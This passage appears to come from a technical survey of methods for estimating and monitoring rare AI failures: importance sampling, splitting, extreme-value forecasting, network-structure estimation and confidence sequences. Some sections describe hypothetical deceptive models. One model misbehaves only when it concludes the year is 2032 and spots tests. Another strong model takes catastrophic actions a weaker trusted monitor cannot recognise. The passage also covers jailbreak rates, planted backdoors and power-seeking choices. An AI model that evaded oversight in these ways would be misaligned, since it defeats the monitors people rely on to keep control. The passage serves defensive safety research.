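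The experiments covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples after training typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token stories, getting within a factor of ten with the same reliability took about 1,100 samples instead of 92 million. Including training, this took about 950 times less computation.

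The savings were smaller when three tokens had to appear in any order. Estimating the probability of the rarest such event, at about 4 in a million, took 11 times less computation than ordinary sampling. Estimating that of the most common, at about 7 in 1,000, took nearly 150 times more, because training took far more computation than sampling.

These experiments show that importance sampling can work at probabilities of 10⁻⁹, but they tested harmless words and used a training signal that closely matched the event. For a real failure, testers would need a signal that covers all the important ways it can happen. Yang and colleagues warn that well-behaved weights in the sample can't certify that the retrained model covers paths to failure that nobody has observed, since a missed path doesn't appear in the data.

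Angell and colleagues guard against this by letting testers mix some of the original model into the unsafe one at every token. This gives every answer some chance of appearing, but that chance can be far too small to help. Even with an equal mixture, an answer of 100 tokens could be up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times rarer in the tests than in use.

### Editing one answer step by step

Physicists have long studied rare events by making many small changes to one example. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained to write children's stories. They cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favored stories with more extreme scores. They strengthened this preference in stages, then reweighted the stories to recover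 their probabilities under the original model.

One of the scores was reading difficulty, a stand-in for unwanted behavior in a model meant for children. Each method used about 400 million tokens. The edited stories revealed outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than 4.2 million directly sampled stories could. Many of the edited stories that scored as hardest to read were extremely repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such texts a high probability although they were unlike anything in its training data.

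The estimates for the rarest events were still changing when the experiment ended. Doubling the number of edits changed some of them by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues think they are probably right only to the order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a story approaches the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token events, it estimated the more common ones accurately but produced no examples of any event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

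### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting divides a rare failure into a series of nested events, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose an agent can delete a company's main database only after getting administrator access and then opening the database. In 1,000 runs, ten get access. The testers save the state of those ten runs and start 100 new copies from each. Of these 1,000 copies, ten open the database. The testers start 100 copies from each of those, and ten delete it:

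failure probability = 10/1,000 × 10/1,000 × 10/1,000 = one in a million

This takes 3,000 runs, whereas ordinary testing would take a million on average to produce one deletion. But if a maintenance script also lets the agent delete the database without administrator access, the product leaves out those deletions.

Many failures have no obvious stages. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift samples toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. Their method samples only from the original model and needs no extra training. Splitting can also work on a model's internal activity, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

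In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a neural network's internal representation of each case to score how close the case is to known failures. At each level they keep roughly the closest tenth, generate new cases like them, and repeat until they reach the failure region. They first tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that misclassified 0.40% of slightly altered images. Their estimates were also about 0.40%, compared with 0.96% for an older splitting method.

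The study then estimated how often an attacking model could jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn of the conversation. The study multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers to get a rate for all users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. This rate is low mostly because attackers are assumed to be rare, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find behavior that the model itself rarely produces.

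The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The error rose to about 42% on a different kind of attack. Recalibrating the method with labeled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

Wang and colleagues also prove what they call a high-probability upper envelope. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every level:

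estimate ≤ true probability / δ

At a δ of 5%, the estimate is therefore at most 20 times the true probability. Despite its name, the envelope doesn't provide the upper limit on the failure rate that is needed to show a system is safe. If the estimate is one in a million, the true probability is at least one in 20 million, but it could be far above one in a million. Even a method that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality.

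The proof assumes that, at every level, the estimated share of cases that move on is no higher on average than the true share, given everything observed at earlier levels. Wang and colleagues report that their experiments satisfied this assumption. But the method sets the estimated share at one tenth for every level except the last and picks each threshold from a finite sample. Sometimes slightly less than a tenth of all possible cases lie above the threshold, so the assumption can hold only approximately.

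### Forecasting the riskiest query

Sampling methods can measure the risk from a particular query, but a deployed model will receive queries that nobody tested. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from these untested queries using each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. A thousand test queries may produce no harmful answers and still differ greatly in their probability of producing one.

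The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the type called Gumbel. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the fraction of values above x is

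1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β) when x is large

The logarithm of this fraction is −(x − μ)/β, so plotting it against the score gives a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries. The choice of a Gumbel distribution rests partly on an analogy with training language models. Picking the riskiest of many queries is also a kind of optimization, and the models' losses follow a similar pattern during training.

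Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. These two points are enough to draw a line:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability reached | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10⁻⁶ (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| Top 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.002 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.017 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

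Each tenfold step toward rarer queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries is that the riskiest one will draw the behavior about 1.7% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would have been 0.3%, about six times lower.

### How accurate the forecasts were

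Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers calculated the probability that each query would produce a specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

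The new method's forecasts had a mean log error of 1.7, or a factor of 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. The new method came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since its mean error was still 1.7, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

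Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate. In the summary that accompanies the paper, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also forecast the aggregate risk more accurately than the baseline, with a mean log error of 1.3 compared with 2.5.

A fixed sentence is a narrow measure of harm because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The mean log error was only 0.17. They also forecast how often a model instructed to take on various jobs and personalities would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with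 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's choices between two written options may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

Importance sampling could provide the elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded questions and used a random 30% of them to predict the worst cases in the rest, with good results. But rewordings of the same question could fall on both sides of the split, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

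### When the pattern changes

A forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the tested queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behavior. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the phrase. If the test misses the phrase, the ten highest scores are the same as if the phrase didn't exist, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But the chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contains the phrase is 86%.

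Safety training doesn't necessarily make forecasts more reliable. If it lowers every score by the same factor, the shape of the tail doesn't change, and forecasts may still be too low for the worst case. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) therefore trains agents so that their failures are easier to forecast. It splits the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a larger set that simulates deployment.

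Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. They say that checking a forecast for millions or billions of queries would be too expensive, and argue that such a forecast needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 90,000 queries to a billion adds about another four orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that the line on that plot stays straight that far.

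The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will resemble future ones for many risks, so developers could take test queries from earlier usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that people may put a more capable model to new uses and that attackers may adapt. In their experiments, the simulated attacker wrote every query from the same instructions and, unlike a real attacker, did not learn from the model's answers.

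Developers could instead search for the worst query, as Uesato and colleagues did for starting positions. Jones and colleagues argue that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss real ones by covering the wrong queries. They think forecasting and searching rely on different assumptions, so developers can weigh one against the other.

They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment on the queries people actually send, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in those queries. The highest elicitation probability can rise before the model gives any harmful answer, so developers might get a warning in time to act. Developers would get no such warning if an attacker's first successful query looked nothing like the earlier ones.

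## Estimating rare failures from a model's internal structure

Some failures may never appear in any test, however cleverly the testers choose their inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that looks for clues about the current year in everything it reads and does something harmful only if it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit and conclude that it is being tested.

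However, the model checks for 2032 on every input, so the cause of the failure is present in its computation even if the failure never appears in its outputs. Hilton's organization, the Alignment Research Center, therefore wants to estimate the probability of a failure by working out how a whole distribution of inputs passes through the network, without having to find an input that triggers the failure.

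### How an estimate can succeed where a search fails

The testers first need a distribution that includes some convincing articles from 2032. They don't know who will be president then, but they can randomly fill in the name and other details they can't predict. Very few of the resulting articles will be convincing, so the testers will probably never sample one.

Suppose, however, that they find three neurons that each check a different detail, and that the model does harm only when all three are active. If each is independently active on one article in a million, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁸. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses the same numbers for a failure with three independent conditions. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for measuring the failure directly.

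This method can use fewer samples only if the three neurons activate independently, which testers can't confirm from the samples. If the neurons were active together on one article in a billion, three million samples would have only a 0.3% chance of including such an article, and the estimate would be a billion times too low. Testers need to understand the network well enough to know why the neurons activate independently.

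The probability of a failure is sometimes easy to estimate even when finding an input that causes it is practically impossible. For example, SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. If a model misbehaves only when this number has one particular value, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the misbehavior. But if we treat the number as random, we can estimate the probability of misbehavior as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

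Developers could also use such estimates in training. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of making the model safer, so the estimator has to stay accurate while the model is trained against it.

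The center argues that a rough estimate may be enough to detect a deceptive model. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive model would take one whenever it misclassified a test as a real opportunity, so its failure rate should be much higher, even if still tiny.

### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimation methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. Their stand-in for a catastrophe was the model choosing one particular token as the most likely next token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn at random from eight distributions, such as Spanish text and Python code.

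To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs from each distribution. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One sampled each input token more or less often according to how much it raised the target token's score. The other changed inputs one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find tokens that matter only in combination.

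The other two methods extrapolated from activations, the numbers a network computes internally. The simpler one measured how far the target token's score fell below the highest score on each input, then fitted a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the target would score highest. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, split each final activation into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else. It then paired every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 samples gave 4.3 billion pairs. The estimate was the share of pairs that would produce the target token, and a sorting step avoided checking each pair. The method treats the two parts as independent, although the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

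Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the simpler one did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

In this experiment, searching for inputs that cause failures worked better than extrapolating from activations. But a search could often find these failures, unlike the one in the 2032 example. Quadratic logit decomposition also used only the final activations, and Hilton expects better methods to use the intermediate layers.

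### How to score an estimate of zero

The ranking also depends on how researchers score errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no input that triggers the event, which happened often for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, testers could not do this in practice, because the true probability is what they are trying to find.

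The paper proposes a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt, between p and q

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes them about as much as overestimates, and at higher values it penalizes them more. When averaging over tokens, the paper multiplies each loss by p^(α − 2), so that an error by a given factor counts about the same for rare and common tokens.

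The paper also applies splitting to activations. The method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, draws samples from it, and moves them in stages toward activations that would produce the target token.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and α set to 1.5, splitting beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α set to 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

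Overestimating a failure's probability is less dangerous than underestimating it, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest events. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. Splitting may also count activations that no actual text can produce.

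### Passing a distribution through a network

These methods still run the model on samples, but in a simple enough network, testers can calculate the probability of failure from the weights alone. Suppose the output is three times one input plus four times another, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The output is then normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. If the network fails when its output exceeds 25, its failure rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Random testing would need about 3.5 million inputs on average to produce one failure.

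Real networks alternate weighted sums like this with nonlinear steps, after which the values are no longer normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks these changes using cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes them, up to the output.

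The study covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The networks are at initialization, meaning that their weights are random and training has not begun. For a network with n neurons per layer, reaching an average squared error of about ε² takes time in proportion to

- n²/ε² by random sampling
- n/ε² by the best version of the algorithm

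The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of about n, ignoring constants that depend on the number of layers. The proof covers sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and normally distributed inputs, and it requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

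Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 random samples, which is too few to reliably estimate probabilities below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, and it beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to nearly two in 100 million.

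The guarantee bounds the average squared error over random networks. It implies that at most 1% of them have a squared error more than 100 times the bound, but it doesn't identify which ones. A trained network is not a random draw, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. When the researchers used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has no guarantee for partly trained networks. The center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for random MLPs.

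### Structure in trained networks

If 65,000 samples contain no failures, the clean-run bound limits any system's failure rate to 46 in a million with 95% confidence. Testers might extrapolate from the activations in those samples and get one in a billion, but that is only a best guess, because none of these methods limits how wrong its estimate can be for a particular trained model.

The Alignment Research Center describes one way that layer-by-layer estimates can go wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that keeps only a summary of each layer doesn't record how the first answer depends on the input. It therefore treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If a failure required 40 such agreements,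 each on a different property, the method would underestimate its probability by a factor of about a trillion.

No known method can quickly and accurately estimate such probabilities for every network, because the problem is at least NP-hard. The center hopes to avoid this obstacle by using information about how training produced the network. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that would let an algorithm reason from the network's structure and match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, a second process could build this explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

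Nobody has proved either conjecture. Doing only as well as sampling also wouldn't be enough for failures too rare to sample, though the center expects to do much better on trained networks because they have so much structure to exploit. Hilton acknowledges that the algorithm might need someone to point out a deliberately planted backdoor, which a dishonest builder has no reason to do.

Two teams that study the mechanisms of trained models have shifted their focus away from understanding those mechanisms fully. Anthropic's interpretability team long had that goal, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic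 Vision for Interpretability*.

The Alignment Research Center doesn't need people to understand its explanations, which could be as large and unreadable as the network, so these changes of direction don't refute its program. But a partial explanation that helps people investigate an incident may be useless for bounding a rare failure, because the omitted part could contain the failure.

### Specifying the event

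An estimator can analyze an event more complex than a single token, as long as the event is defined exactly. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. The estimator would then have to analyze both models together.

For catastrophes, the center proposes that a weaker but trusted AI system examine each action the stronger model suggests. The weaker system could have more time than the stronger model and could question it about each part of its plan. The estimate would be the probability that the weaker system raises an alarm. If the weaker system recognizes only one catastrophic action in 1,000, the estimate will be 1,000 times too low, but it could still show that the stronger model sometimes chooses such actions.

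If the stronger model can identify a catastrophic action that the weaker system can never recognize, it can take that action while the estimate stays at zero. False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. If harmless models trigger them more often than deceptive models make mistakes, the estimate can't be used to distinguish the two. The center says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that avoids both problems.

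## Tracking failure rates during deployment

After release, every use of a model is a trial drawn from the deployment distribution, so a company can keep updating its estimate of the failure rate for as long as the model stays in service. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so a company that checks its results every day cannot rely on one.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

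Suppose the company computes a 95% confidence interval every evening from all the data so far. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true failure rate, but the chance that at least one has missed it grows with the number of evenings. If the sampling errors follow a bell curve and every day adds the same amount of data, this chance is about 14% after five evenings, 19% after ten and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

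Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this by simulating 1,000 sequences of yes-or-no results with a true rate of 60%. They recalculated an ordinary lower limit on the rate as results arrived, with an allowed error of 10%. Before long, the limit had exceeded the true rate at least once in more than 10% of the sequences.

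The mistake is common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

A safety team could make the same mistake with the clean-run bound. Suppose the team wants to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, which takes 3.0 million clean uses at 95% confidence. After every failure, the team restarts the count without changing the model. A model with a true failure rate of one in a million has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass, on average after about 19 million uses.

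One remedy is to divide the allowed error among the checks, for example half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that intervals built this way stop shrinking as data accumulate. Dividing the error more evenly lets them shrink, but they remain wider than necessary because the method doesn't account for how much data successive checks share.

### Confidence sequences

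A confidence sequence is a running series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value at once. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies a weaker condition:

- ordinary interval: for every t, the probability that interval t contains the true value is at least 1 − δ
- confidence sequence: the probability that, for every t, interval t contains the true value is at least 1 − δ

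*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence, unlike a series of ordinary confidence intervals, has "for every t" inside the probability statement. The guarantee therefore holds even if the company checks the failure rate as often as it likes and stops for any reason, including that it likes the current result.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several ways to construct one. For losses between 0 and 1, their simplest formula puts the true average within this distance of the observed average after t uses:

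0.85 × √( [ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)] / t )

With a δ of 5%, the margin after 10,000 uses is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed sample size. The extra term, ln ln(2t), grows so slowly that the first margin is still only about 1.6 times the second after a million uses. Howard and colleagues also describe a numerical method that keeps the interval less than twice as wide as an ordinary one while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

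These margins are far too wide for rare failures. After a million uses without a failure, the formula still gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. A method based on betting gives a much lower limit.

### Betting against a failure rate

In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if a gambler starts with $1, can't borrow, and plays a game that is fair or stacked against them, the probability that they ever reach 1/δ dollars is at most δ. If δ is 5%, for example, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

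To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/δ dollars. No strategy can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so the gambler's expected wealth is never more than $1. If the probability of reaching 1/δ were greater than δ, those wins alone would push the expected wealth above δ × 1/δ = $1, which is impossible. This result, Ville's inequality, also limits how often a Bayesian learner becomes nearly certain that a true hypothesis is false.

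To test a claim, a statistician bets against it in a game that would be fair or losing if the claim were true. If the statistician's wealth reaches 1/δ times its starting value, the statistician rejects the claim. The chance of ever rejecting a true claim this way is at most δ.

The running wealth in such a game is an e-process, a score that never falls below zero and, if the claim being tested is true, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when someone stops tracking it. A claim such as "the failure rate is at least ε" covers many possible rates, and the limit on expected value must hold for all of them. Ramdas and colleagues describe an e-process as the lowest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each possibility the claim covers.

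Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use this method to build confidence sequences. They run a separate game for every candidate value m of the average loss. After a loss X, the wealth in that game is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

The bettor chooses λ before seeing X, from a range that keeps the wealth from going negative. If m is the true average, the expected multiplier is 1 for any λ, so the game is fair. At any time, the interval contains every m for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ.

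Suppose the claim is that a model fails on at least a fraction ε of uses. The boldest possible bet sets λ at −1/(1 − ε). The wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − ε) after each clean use and drops to zero at a failure. If the failure rate is exactly ε, the expected multiplier is

(1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) + ε × 0 = 1

If the failure rate is higher than ε, the game loses money on average. With ε at one in a million, the wealth grows by a millionth of its value with each failure-free use and reaches $20 after about 3.0 million of them. A test with a fixed sample size needs the same number, so the company can check this result continuously without needing more uses.

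The drawback is that one failure wipes out the bettor's wealth, and no later record, however good, can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". A more cautious bettor divides the starting dollar among several bets. A bet designed for a true failure rate q below ε multiplies its share by (1 − q)/(1 − ε) after a clean use and by q/ε after a failure. This is also a fair game if the true rate is ε. A failure shrinks the share but doesn't wipe it out, unless q is zero, which gives the boldest bet again.

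The table shows how many uses it takes to reject a failure rate of one in a million with a δ of 5%. The mixed bet spreads the dollar evenly over all values of q between zero and ε. The fixed test requires the company to decide in advance how long to test and how many failures to allow.

| Failures | Fixed test | Boldest bet | Mixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 4.5 million |
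| 1 | 4.7 million | never | 6.9 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | never | 8.9 million |

A tracking method that still works after a failure needs about 50% more uses if none occurs, but the company doesn't have to guess beforehand how many failures there will be.

### When conditions change

The betting test doesn't require uses to be independent. The game remains fair or losing as long as every use has at least an ε chance of failure, given everything that happened before it. But rejecting the claim that every use meets this condition shows only that some uses had a failure chance below ε.

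The company can make a stronger claim if no use fails. If the uses are independent and have different failure probabilities, the chance that all n go well is at most (1 − average probability)ⁿ. So 3.0 million uses without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probabilities over those uses averaged less than one in a million. When some uses fail, the standard betting method requires every use to have the same expected loss, but Howard and colleagues have other constructions that track a changing average.

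This average covers only past uses. Suppose a model has no chance of failing in its first ten million uses, and then a new tool raises its failure probability to one in 1,000. After another 1,000 uses, the average is still about one in ten million. The company's upper limit on the average can be correct even though the next use has a failure probability 10,000 times the average.

A long good record also delays an alarm based on the average error rate. If a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 15% when conditions change, an alarm set for an average above 10% won't go off until the model has worked under the new conditions for as long as it worked under the old ones.

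*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) avoids part of this delay by building a second confidence sequence backward from the newest observation. The method raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals no longer overlap, since no single value is then consistent with both. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2δ) observations, or 1,000 when δ is 0.0005. This guarantee is weaker than one that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm small, but it allows faster detection.

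Even this method can detect failures only after they occur. If the failure rate rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the first failure under the new conditions will come after about a million uses on average.

### Why an alarm can come too late

An alarm requires evidence that the failure rate is too high. Before the first failure, the data are consistent with a rate of zero, so a valid lower limit on the rate must stay at zero. If each failure is a catastrophe, an alarm based on counting failures can't go off until at least one catastrophe has happened.

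Counting uses without a catastrophe still gives an informative upper limit on the failure rate, but collecting this evidence during deployment exposes people to the risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes 3.0 million uses without a catastrophe. A model that does fail once in a million uses has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe before it reaches that number.

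The company therefore has to track something it can observe before a catastrophe. It could count near misses, such as dangerous commands that a reviewer blocks, or score partly finished answers. It could also track ordinary errors, or how well a model of the environment predicts what happens next. A confidence sequence can give a guarantee about any of these quantities, but the company needs a separate argument to connect the quantity to catastrophes.

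### Detecting harmful shifts with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor for ordinary errors that many later studies build on. It ignores changes in the inputs unless they make the model perform worse. Before release, the company computes an upper limit on the model's average loss from labeled examples. During deployment, it uses a confidence sequence to compute a lower limit on the average loss so far. The monitor raises an alarm when

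lower limit in deployment > upper limit before release + tolerance

If each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. This holds even if the deployment distribution keeps changing, as long as the losses are bounded and the examples are independent.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits classified batches of 50 distorted ones. The tolerance was a 10-point increase in the error rate. Across 50 runs, clean digits did not reduce performance, and the only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digits in a random direction, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

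The margins determine how soon the monitor can raise an alarm. In simulations with 1,000 labeled examples from before release, the margin on the earlier error rate was about 2.5 percentage points and the tolerance was 5 points. The measured error rate had to rise by more than 7.5 points, plus the margin on the deployment data, before the monitor could raise an alarm. Such a monitor can detect that a medical classifier has become unreliable, but not that a failure rate has risen from one in a billion to one in a million.

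The guarantee also limits only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the model is safe. To show safety, the company needs an upper limit on the loss in deployment.

### Replacing missing labels

The monitor also needs the correct answer for at least some uses, though these labels can arrive late. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with the model's own uncertainty. The paper studies image classifiers that continually adjust themselves to new, unlabeled images. This adjustment can keep a classifier useful for longer but can also ruin it.

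The monitor measures the share of deployment inputs on which the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, then subtracts the share of earlier, labeled examples on which the model was uncertain but correct. Suppose the model is highly uncertain about 30% of new images and was uncertain but correct on 8% of the earlier ones. The monitor's lower bound on the error rate is then about 22%, before allowing for sampling error.

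This inference assumes that the model hasn't become uncertain about many more images that it still classifies correctly. More precisely, the share of these images in deployment must not exceed their earlier share plus the share of images that the model misclassifies with low uncertainty. The company can't check this without labels.

Schirmer and colleagues had the labels, so they could check the monitor's alarms against the actual error rate. They allowed a 20% probability of false alarm and tolerated a rise in the error rate of up to 5 percentage points. On severely corrupted images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all the adaptation methods they tested. It raised no alarm on normal images, or on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label.

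The assumption mostly held, apart from small violations in the first steps and a persistent one for a model that didn't adapt. But for methods that adjust only the last layer, uncertainty separated errors from correct answers so poorly that the monitor missed severe shifts. Measuring each image's distance from typical examples of its class worked better.

If its assumption holds, the unlabeled monitor can't raise an alarm before the labeled one does. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful. Uncertainty would also be a poor warning of deliberate harm, because a model can take a harmful action with complete confidence.

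A company that can afford a few labels doesn't need this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another AI model label most of the data, then use a small number of true labels to correct its mistakes:

estimated error rate = rate according to AI labels on unlabeled cases + (true rate − rate according to AI labels) on labeled cases

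Suppose the AI labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabeled cases. On the labeled cases, they imply 9% but the true rate is 12%, which is 3 percentage points higher. Adding that difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 11%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the AI labels are, though better labels make it more precise.

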